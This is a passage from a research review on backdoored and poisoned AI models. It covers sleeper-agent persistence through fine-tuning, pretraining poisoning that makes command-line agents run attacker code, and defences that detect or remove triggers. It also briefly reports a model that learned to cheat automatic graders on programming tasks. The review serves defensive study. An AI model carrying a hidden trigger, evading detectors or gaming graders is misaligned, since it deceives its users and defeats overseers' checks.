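| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

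All five models had an ASR of 100% when implanting ended, so ASR at that point did not predict which backdoors would survive. The optimiser affected survival, which suggests that two training procedures can produce equally reliable backdoors that differ in persistence.

The researchers suspect the pirate style spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the hostile sentence. This fits the gradient argument, because pirate answers require a large change on every prompt, while ordinary answers require little. But when they trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor returned without any new poison. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and came back later in the same run, so a single test in the middle of training could wrongly suggest it was gone.

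The learning rate also had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. Both rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the training caused a moderate loss of ability. For the most persistent 8B model, the researchers also tried updating all the parameters. The strongest version with pirate answers halved the ASR but lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

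These results reverse the earlier finding about reasoning and give weak evidence against the one about size, but other differences may have affected them. The 8B model that kept its backdoor best had trained on 37 million tokens of output, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. Hubinger and colleagues also started from a model trained only to be helpful, whereas the later researchers started from models with safety training and did not repeat the reinforcement learning or adversarial training. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor but could not test this.

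Further training has removed other backdoors of this kind more easily. The same researchers took backdoored models from three other sources and removed the behaviour by training them on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability. A personal replication with small models, described in a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that training could both install and remove the backdoor almost immediately.

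### When the cleanup data contain the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can include it in the new training data, paired with correct answers. The technical report *suppression hierarchy* tests this on three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The trigger was a cue in a multiple-choice question, such as an invented authority's opinion. The researchers first trained each model to follow the cue even when it pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried to train the models to answer questions with the same cues correctly.

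| Cleanup method | Average fall in cue-following, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83 | 63 to 95 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO and PPO) | 13 | 0 to 98 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 9 | 0 to 69 |

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers follow the cue, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight independent samples, each with probability $p$ of following the cue, this happens with probability $p^8$, which is 92% for $p=0.99$ and 99.9% for $p=0.9999$. The model therefore learns from fewer prompts when the backdoor is more reliable. Results also vary by random seed. With one cue on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO reduced cue-following by 82 and 77 points with two seeds and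 did not reduce it with a third.

The report attributes DPO's failure to a loss that converges while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the model almost always follows the cue and gives the correct answer with a probability of one in a million. Training that raises this to one in a thousand multiplies the correct answer's odds by about 1,000. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss then falls from 0.69 to about 0.001, but the model still follows the cue 99.9% of the time. This may not explain the runs with the largest model, where the reported loss fell to −7.70. The standard DPO loss is never negative, so those runs must have used a different loss or recorded a different quantity.

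Supervised fine-tuning succeeded, but in the 20-billion-parameter model it mostly removed an existing tendency, since that model followed the three cues 89% to 98% of the time before anyone implanted anything. The defender also knew exactly which cues to include in the fine-tuning data, as the report acknowledges, and a defender who does not know the trigger would not have such data.

### Backdoors planted before the model becomes an agent

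Poison in pretraining data has to survive all the training that follows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies the whole process. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at the command line, first with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. The attacker's goal was to make the model issue a command that runs the attacker's code.

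They tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and an ordinary string that may already occur in a user's request. They also compared two poison designs, declaration-based and demonstration-based. The table shows results for the declaration-based design, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest seed results in brackets. Pass@32 allows 32 attempts at each prompt, and Pass@1 allows one.

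| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after pretraining | Pass@32 after all stages | Pass@1 after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0–1.7) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 0.1% (0–0.2) |
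| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The backdoor became stronger during clean training. The researchers attribute this to supervised fine-tuning, which they say taught the model the conversation format in which an agent works. DPO and GRPO then had little effect. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The persistence ratio would be misleading here because the first measurement could not activate the backdoor, even though it was already present.

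Pass@32 and Pass@1 also measure rather different threats. With the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command in 1.8% of samples. If that rate were the same for every prompt, Pass@32 would be about 44%, but it was 10.5%. The backdoor was therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, where it fired in roughly one sample in six, and it never fired in 32 attempts on the others. With the ordinary trigger, it fired in about half of all samples.

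The poison's design mattered as much as the model's size. With the demonstration-based design and the ordinary trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 was 3.2% and its Pass@1 was 0.1%. With the rare trigger, both were about zero.

False activations were very rare. After the clean training stages, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples. The researchers do not report an equivalent test for the ordinary trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, which the researchers had excluded from the rare-trigger prompts because such requests might activate the backdoor by themselves. Models without poison never issued the command, so the poison caused the behaviour, but some of the 92.7% may be due to the type of request rather than the trigger.

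The runs with less poison used only one seed each, so they are hard to interpret. For the largest model with the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000. The run with 0.1% poison in this series reached 20.0%, the highest of the three seeds in the table and almost twice their average. None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor, although Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

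The attack success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That expectation is an extrapolation from three seeds and three model sizes, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters.

### Do agreeing gradients explain persistence?

In their paper, which appeared in December 2025, Cui and colleagues link persistence to agreement between the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the clean task should also strengthen the backdoor. Their main bound is

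$$L_b(\theta+\delta)\ \le\ L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-vG\Delta\cos\varphi,$$

where $L_b$ is the backdoor loss, $\delta$ the change in the parameters, $\Delta$ a limit on its length and $\varphi$ the angle between the gradients. The other letters are positive constants.

Cui and colleagues conclude that perfectly aligned gradients keep the backdoor loss from rising. By their own formula, this holds only if the change is small enough:

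$$\Delta\le\frac{2vG\cos\varphi}{\beta}.$$

The proof also assumes that all further training is one step along the clean gradient and that the loss on the original clean task does not rise. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, often on another task with a different gradient.

The experiments partly support this argument. Cui and colleagues poisoned 40% of a dataset for judging the sentiment of film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a backdoor with a gradient similarity of 0.60 kept an ASR of 100%, while one with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the simple argument, clean training should have strengthened the second backdoor slightly. The gradients may have changed direction during training. The paper gives similarities for only these two backdoors, too few to establish a relationship.

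Ordinary backdoors did much worse in the larger models. After the same clean fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 46% to 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 87% to 4% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoors with aligned gradients stayed at 100% on both.

Cui and colleagues also tested a case where the assumption about the clean task fails, by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model further on mathematics and programming. Without any film reviews in the new data, accuracy on reviews fell to 81% and the ASR to 67%. When they mixed in 2,000 clean reviews, accuracy was 88% and the ASR stayed at 100%. Freezing some of the parameters gave an accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 100%, but the model then learned little programming. Users who take care to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve its backdoor too.

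### What removes a backdoor?

Removal is easiest when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a language model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts and find a direction $b$, of length 1, that separates the two. A basic edit then removes this direction from everything that a weight matrix $W$ can output:

$$W'=W-b\,(b^\top W).$$

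This stops the backdoor but makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse them. Their full method, NEEDLE, keeps four refusal directions intact. It reduced the ASR to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code and had the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared.

Further training also removes backdoors well once the trigger is known. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first recovers the trigger from the model, then trains the model on its own outputs for 512 clean prompts. Over 12 groups of tests, the average ASR fell from 95% to 1%, while a score for ordinary usefulness fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

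A defender who doesn't know the trigger can implant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes this method, which also weakens the original backdoor if the two rely on the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors in a similar way and reports average attack success rates of 2.9% to 5.9% on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ordinary accuracy still above 94%.

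Developers can also prepare for poisoning before training starts. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method that adds several specialised blocks to a model and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them during training. Switching off that block reduced the ASR from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests across four model families.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks and defences under the same conditions. They found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another phase, and that how well a defence works depends on the model.

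### Suppressed or erased?

A backdoor can remain in the parameters even if the ASR is zero after cleanup. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tested this on backdoors in LoRA adapters, which people often share online. Its basic edit, similar to the one in NEEDLE, reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. The edit didn't require knowing the trigger, because harmless polite phrases at the end of a prompt revealed almost the same direction as the trigger.

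Fu and Gao then fine-tuned the edited models on five poisoned examples. After one pass through these examples, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the defences they tried, including NEEDLE. One of the other defences removes directions on both sides of the adapter, and Antipov reports that it cuts the ASR from nearly 100% to below 10%. In Fu and Gao's tests, after a single round of this two-sided editing and one pass through the poisoned examples, the ASR was 48.7% in one version and above 90% in another.

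By comparison, a model that had never had the backdoor had an ASR of 0% after one pass through the five examples and 100% after two, so the traces left by the edits saved an attacker only one pass. Anyone able to train the model on poisoned examples could implant a new backdoor almost as quickly, so this test is better evidence of what remains in the parameters than of the danger to users. The return of the backdoor after pirate training is more worrying in practice, because it needed only clean data.

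Fu and Gao's own method removes more directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. This gave an ASR of about 1% after one pass and 43% after two, averaged over three seeds with 50 prompts each. The clean model's ASR reached 100% after two passes, so the harmless directions gave some protection against a new backdoor as well as removing the old one. With a substitute for the harmless adapter that is easier to produce, the ASR after two passes was 67%.

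## Are reliable backdoors easier to detect?

A backdoor that fires every time the trigger appears has to override the model's ordinary answer every time, so one might expect it to leave larger traces than a backdoor that fires occasionally. Detection also depends on where a defender looks, because a backdoor can be stealthy in four ways. The poisoned data can look normal to a person or pass a filter. The model can perform normally on clean inputs. Its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input, can look normal. And the backdoor can stay inactive without the trigger, so that nobody discovers it by accident.

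An attack can be harder to detect by one method and easier by another. The number lists in the German experiment looked harmless, but in a student trained on the full mixture, the trigger strongly shifted the activations. Software can sometimes detect poisoned examples even when their labels are correct. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested an older detector called Spectral Signatures, which discards training examples with unusual activations. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defence, networks correctly classified 42% of triggered images after a clean-label attack and 11% after a dirty-label one. Discarding the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to 86%, close to normal, for the clean-label attack, but only to 13% for the dirty-label one.

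### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. A detector that caught this backdoor would have to flag cats in hats, which could also appear in a dataset that nobody had tampered with.

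Networks can learn triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". Training linked these features to these labels just as it links a planted trigger to its target label.

Every detector relies on an assumption, such as that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the activations, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

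They define strength by what one more example does. Let $g(k)$ be the average score that networks give to the label of an image with the feature, when $k$ other images with that feature are in the training set. The strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A working backdoor has a low $g(0)$ and a high $g(p)$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned images. The strength must therefore be at least

$$\frac{g(p)-g(0)}{p}$$

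for some $k$ between 0 and $p$. This supports the assumption, but it also shows that strength differs from reliability. Suppose that the score rises from −5 to 5 and then levels off. With 500 poisoned images, the average strength is 0.02 per image. With 2,500, it is 0.004, although the second backdoor is at least as reliable.

### Searching for examples that support each other

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated a weight $w_{ij}$, which gives how much including image $i$ in training raises the score of image $j$. Poisoned images should raise one another's scores. The search looks for a group $G$ of $p$ images, out of $n$ in total, that maximises

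$$\sum_{j\in G}\Big(\sum_{i\in G}w_{ij}-\frac pn\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{ij}\Big).$$

The first inner sum is the support that image $j$ gets from the group, and the second term is what it would get on average from a random group of the same size.

An exact search would take too long, and the defender does not know $p$. The researchers therefore tried several group sizes, ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each size, and scored every image by how often it was in the chosen group. They discarded the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one experiment) and trained a new network on the rest.

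The table shows the eight experiments. An accuracy of about 10% on triggered images means the backdoor nearly always works. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Labels | Poisoning rate | Accuracy on triggered images, no defence | AUC of the score | Accuracy on triggered images after removal |
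|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 0.94 | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 0.92 | 83.1% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6% | 0.74 | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 0.80 | 83.7% |
| Correct, images altered | 1.5% | 75.6% | 0.93 | 83.7% |
| Correct, images altered | 5% | 41.9% | 0.93 | 84.8% |
| Correct, images unaltered | 5% | 71.7% | 0.91 | 84.0% |
| Correct, images unaltered | 10% | 52.1% | 0.96 | 84.7% |

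The defence worked in all eight cases but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The more reliable backdoors were not easier to detect. The most reliable one (fourth row) was detected with an AUC of 0.80, and the least reliable (fifth row) with an AUC of 0.93.

In the second experiment, the assumption failed at first. The researchers trained on half of the dataset, which still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of 0.61. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. They diagnosed the problem from how the score changed with the number of poisoned images, which a defender could not do without knowing which images were poisoned. A defender could try several fractions, but each would require training another large set of networks.

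### How fast a model learns the poison

Defences that look for unusually low losses rely on the network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, the network learned some kinds of poisoned example faster than clean ones and others more slowly. With one optimised trigger, the loss on poisoned examples was higher than on clean ones for the first ten passes through the data and lower afterwards. With a trigger of blended noise, which loss was higher depended on the poisoning rate.

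The BaDLoss defence therefore looks for examples whose loss changes in any unusual way during training. The defender needs 250 examples known to be clean. BaDLoss first trains a model for 30% of the normal training time and records every example's loss after each pass through the data. It then compares each example's record with the 50 most similar records among the known clean examples, discards the 40% of the training data that differ most, and retrains from scratch on the rest.

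They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 one at a time. The table shows the ASR.

| Trigger | No defence | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.9% | 1.0% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% | 0.9% |
| Blended noise | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| Blended pattern | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| Faint stripes, correct labels | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| Optimised pattern, correct labels | 75.6% | 0.7% |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 0.8% |

Here the defence weakened every backdoor except the least reliable one. The pattern does not hold on a traffic-sign dataset, where the ASR under BaDLoss fell from 98.5% to 67% for the blended noise and rose from 57% to 61% for the stripes. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, had a much lower average ASR on the traffic signs, 10% compared with 33%, and kept more clean accuracy.

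BaDLoss does best when a dataset contains several backdoors at once, which could happen if unconnected attackers poison the same public data. With all the attacks present, clean accuracy fell by less than one point, and the networks learned nearly all of the backdoors. The single-pixel trigger, which had failed on the traffic signs when used alone, succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others. With BaDLoss, the average ASR was 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the traffic signs, compared with 63% and 75% for the other defences. One of these, Neural Cleanse, does worse in this setting because it looks for a class that is unusually easy to trigger, and no class stands out if many have backdoors.

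Discarding so much data lowers clean accuracy, which fell from an average of 91.9% to 85.1% in the single-attack tests. In the combined test, poisoned images made up about 8% of CIFAR-10, so at least four fifths of the discarded images were clean. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may be affected most, because a network's loss on them is less stable.

### Attention that drifts to the trigger

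A defender who receives a finished model has no losses to examine, but can look at the model's attention, which a trigger tends to draw away from other words. In one of Lyu's backdoored text classifiers, an attention head attended to "brilliant" in a clean review, but to the trigger, "entirely", when that word was present. Heads that normally attend to punctuation or to words with little meaning also drifted to the trigger. Switching off the drifting heads made the models more accurate on poisoned text, so the drift helps produce the wrong answers. Lyu's detector, AttenTD, looks for this drift.

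More attention to the trigger does not always make a model look unusual overall. The average spread of attention was similar in models trained with and without Trojan Attention Loss, which strengthens a backdoor by forcing attention onto the trigger. A measure that averages over all heads can miss a change that appears only in some heads and only when the trigger is present.

A second detector in the dissertation, TABDet, examines the model's output scores instead. It tries a large set of candidate triggers and looks at the lowest scores that the model gives to correct labels. These scores were noticeably lower for backdoored models than for clean ones.

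### Comparing a model with its original

When the original model is public, a defender can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on the same backdoored models. Each method produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. The researchers measured how highly each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, out of about 72,600 candidates.

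The most successful method compares weights. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers read. For the matrices that write this output, the method takes the difference between the two models and splits it into separate directions:

$$W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $u_i$ is what fine-tuning makes the layer add when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The method keeps the few terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ and translates each $u_i$ into words by estimating its average effect on the model's final output.

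A second method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the average activations of the two models on ordinary text. A third, Diff Mining, compares the models' output probabilities. Neither choosing the texts nor applying the methods involves any knowledge of the trigger.

The table sets the ranks beside each backdoor's reliability. All the models are versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters.

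| Trigger and target behaviour | ASR | False activation rate | Rank from weights | Rank from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tag; a repeated hostile sentence | 100% | 1% | 2 | 267 |
| A code; a remark about whales | 94% | 0% | 1 | 131 |
| A rare word; compliance with harmful requests (all parameters trained) | 95% | 0% | 7 | 1,540 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 73% | 5% | 1 | 6,568 |
| Classical music; a remark about whales | 79% | 2% | 4 | 61 |
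| Elon Musk; a negative view of him | 100% | 1% | 20 | 2,209 |

Reliability does not predict the rank here either. The backdoor about Musk always fired and was the hardest to find from the weights. Whether one word sums up the behaviour seems to matter more. Diff Mining ranked the target word first for both whale backdoors and second for the hostile sentence, but 116th for the Musk backdoor. For that backdoor, the researchers had to accept any of 12 words of negative judgement, since no single word sums it up.

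Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In the LoRA row, the method appeared to succeed because it found words such as "illegal" and "unethical", but these words ranked just as high for the control. Both models had been trained on refusals, so the method had detected a change in how the model refuses, not the backdoor.

A related method searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by finding the words that the layers have learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the last four models in the table. It also ranked these words high for the control models, because their training data contained the words just as often. A high-ranked word is therefore only a candidate, and an auditor still has to test it by adding it to ordinary prompts.

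### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also compare a suspect with a clean model, but first remove the harmless differences. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h(x)$ is the suspect's activation for prompt $x$ and $h_\theta(x)$ the copy's, training minimises the average of

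$$\lVert h_\theta(x)-h(x)\rVert^2$$

summed over the layers. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour and not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ.

One of their models replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. On new examples of this trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above that for ordinary prompts. It was also 6.1 standard deviations higher on general questions about Harry Potter and 2.7 higher on prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series, though neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition. The backdoor was stealthy in the fourth sense, since its training included near misses with normal answers, but an auditor could still use these smaller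 differences to learn roughly what the trigger concerns without ever activating it.

The study tested eight backdoored models, four of its own and four from other researchers, with the same 518 groups of prompts. The triggers stood 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The rankings of the groups were well above chance for every model, though far from perfect. They were worst for a copy of the sleeper agent whose trigger is a literal tag. A tag has few related topics, so a general collection of prompts is unlikely to include prompts close to it.

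A group's score in the top 5% is not strong evidence on its own, because 26 of the 518 groups will always score that high. The auditor also has to recognise which of these groups point to a real problem. A language model wrote the groups and judged their relevance. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so the results might be weaker without such requests.

In one test, they repeatedly measured how well a backdoor worked during training and how far the related group stood out. The group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. The group kept rising until the backdoor became stable. In this case, the backdoor became easier to detect as it became more reliable, but the defender did not have to wait until it was reliable to detect it.

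Some training objectives aim to reduce such traces. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on one backdoor and badly weakened it, but the approach succeeded against several of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared.

### When the known trigger stops working

Detectors and repairs that target one trigger may underestimate how much of the backdoor remains in the model. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a backdoor creates a region of internal activity that leads to the target label, and that the original trigger is only one way to reach it.

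As in NEEDLE, they found the backdoor's direction by comparing activations on triggered and clean inputs. In one CIFAR-10 network, moving the activations of clean images along this direction raised the probability of the target label from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the usual distance, and to almost 100% at the full distance. They then searched for small changes to each image that would produce the target label and move the activations in the same direction.

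The table shows how often the original trigger and these alternatives worked after two repairs, BAN and NAD, for four attacks on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network's internal activity.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
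| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warped image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Overlaid picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| A different trigger for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs remove the trigger but leave the backdoor. The table makes this evidence look stronger than it is. They optimised the changes separately for each image, and small optimised changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor. They do not report how often the same search succeeds on a clean network, so some or all of these successes may be unrelated to the backdoor. Before any repair, a search that ignored the backdoor's direction did about as well, reaching 98% for the patch attack even with only very slight pixel changes. A single alternative trigger that worked on most images, and only in poisoned networks, would be much better evidence.

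If the conclusion is right, it helps defenders as well as attackers. A defender could detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because any input that reaches the same region would be enough.

### Years of blind tests

The largest body of evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The organisers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's results for images, text, games and cybersecurity.

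The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but the signal is weaker in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that forces the model towards a particular output. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful. One team's version had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 across 11 rounds on images and text, with the AUC here calculated over whole models instead of training examples. Other teams' results varied more, with an AUC as low as 0.61 in one image round.

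Several detectors scored a perfect 1.00 in a round on language models. One of them, BAIT, shows how a backdoor's strength can make it easier to detect. Training a model to produce a fixed target text teaches it to follow each word of the text with the next. If a detector adds the first word to the end of some ordinary prompts, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation that the model predicts with unusual certainty. On 125 models, its AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five older methods. BAIT needs a fixed text to recover, so this result provides little evidence about backdoors that change a model's opinions or topics.

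Detectors that worked on one test often did not work on another. They tended to overfit to the models in a particular round and were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial work. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned natural shortcuts, like the tennis ball, that behave much like planted triggers.

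### Does a lower success rate hide a backdoor?

To test whether reliable backdoors are easier to detect, TrojAI's organisers used models that they had excluded from earlier rounds because the backdoors did not work well enough. In a question-answering round, a backdoor had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely the triggered answers matched the target. The rejected models scored below 0.6, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. The organisers ran every submitted detector on them, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05.

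Language models gave a different result. The original round required an ASR above 95% for every trigger. The organisers ran the top detectors from four teams, all with a perfect AUC, on 12 models that fell below this threshold. Some detectors still did well, but at least one dropped to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but a fall from perfect to chance is too large to dismiss as noise. The rejected models may also have differed from the accepted ones in other ways.

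Another analysis of the same language-model round suggests that one such difference is the design of the poison. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect when the backdoor was active. The probes did better on models with a higher ASR, but the models fell into two groups. Where the poisoned examples placed the target text immediately after the trigger, the best probes had an average AUC of 0.998. Where the target text could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. The correlation between ASR and detection was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second, so the design of the poison explained detection much better than ASR did.

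The kind of trigger can also matter more than reliability. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to recover triggers from one image network with known backdoors, and 100 people then tried to identify each recovered trigger from eight options. The table shows average results over four triggers of each kind for FEUD, the method from one of TrojAI's evaluation teams.

| Trigger | Average ASR | People who identified the recovered trigger |
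|---|---|---|
| A patch, such as a smiling face | 94.8% | 59% |
| A style, such as the texture of wood | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| An object in the scene, such as a fork | 37.4% | 63% |

Style triggers were as reliable as patch triggers, but people were no better than chance at identifying them. Object triggers were far less reliable and the easiest to identify. FEUD was designed for patches, and objects are easier to name than textures, so these results measure how well people can recognise a trigger, not whether a detector would flag the backdoor.

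A theoretical analysis by a team from Indiana University may explain why the results vary so much. It treats detectability as the distance between what the backdoored model does and what a clean one would do. The distance grows with the number of inputs on which the backdoor works, including those with a slightly altered trigger. It also grows when the model behaves oddly on inputs without the trigger. Raising the ASR should therefore make a backdoor easier to detect, while lowering the false activation rate should make it harder, so training that does both could move detectability in either direction.

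### Are model organisms a fair test?

Most tests of detectors use backdoors that researchers deliberately made strong. TrojAI's language-model round required an ASR above 95%, and Masiak and colleagues required at least 90% for their 75 organisms. The poison is also concentrated. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up less than 0.01% of the training text. If the same backdoor were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the largest weight changes would probably reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

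Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors planted for experiments may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally, and their results partly support this. They tested two Chinese models for censorship of sensitive political topics, a behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. These topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in one model and 0.9 in the other, compared with at least 7 for the backdoors. In the second model, no relevant group ranked among the ten highest. The comparison is imperfect because models from different developers also handle sensitive questions differently for innocent reasons, and the researchers could not establish that the behaviour was deliberate.

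The method worked better on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The one relevant group, about how automatic graders work, ranked first out of 518. But nearly all of that model's later training involved graded tasks, so the method may have detected the subject of the training rather than the cheating. Testing a control model trained on the same tasks without the cheating would help show which it detected.

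TrojAI tests for planted backdoors, so flagging a clean model because of a natural shortcut counts as a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a flaw that somebody could exploit. Reese and colleagues suggest using some of the programme's methods to find such flaws. That would require a test that counts finding them as a success.

A fairer test would vary reliability while holding the trigger, target and poison design fixed, for example by saving the same model at several points during training. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for only one backdoor. A detector that scores perfectly on models with an ASR above 95% may still miss a backdoor that fires on 30% of attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times.
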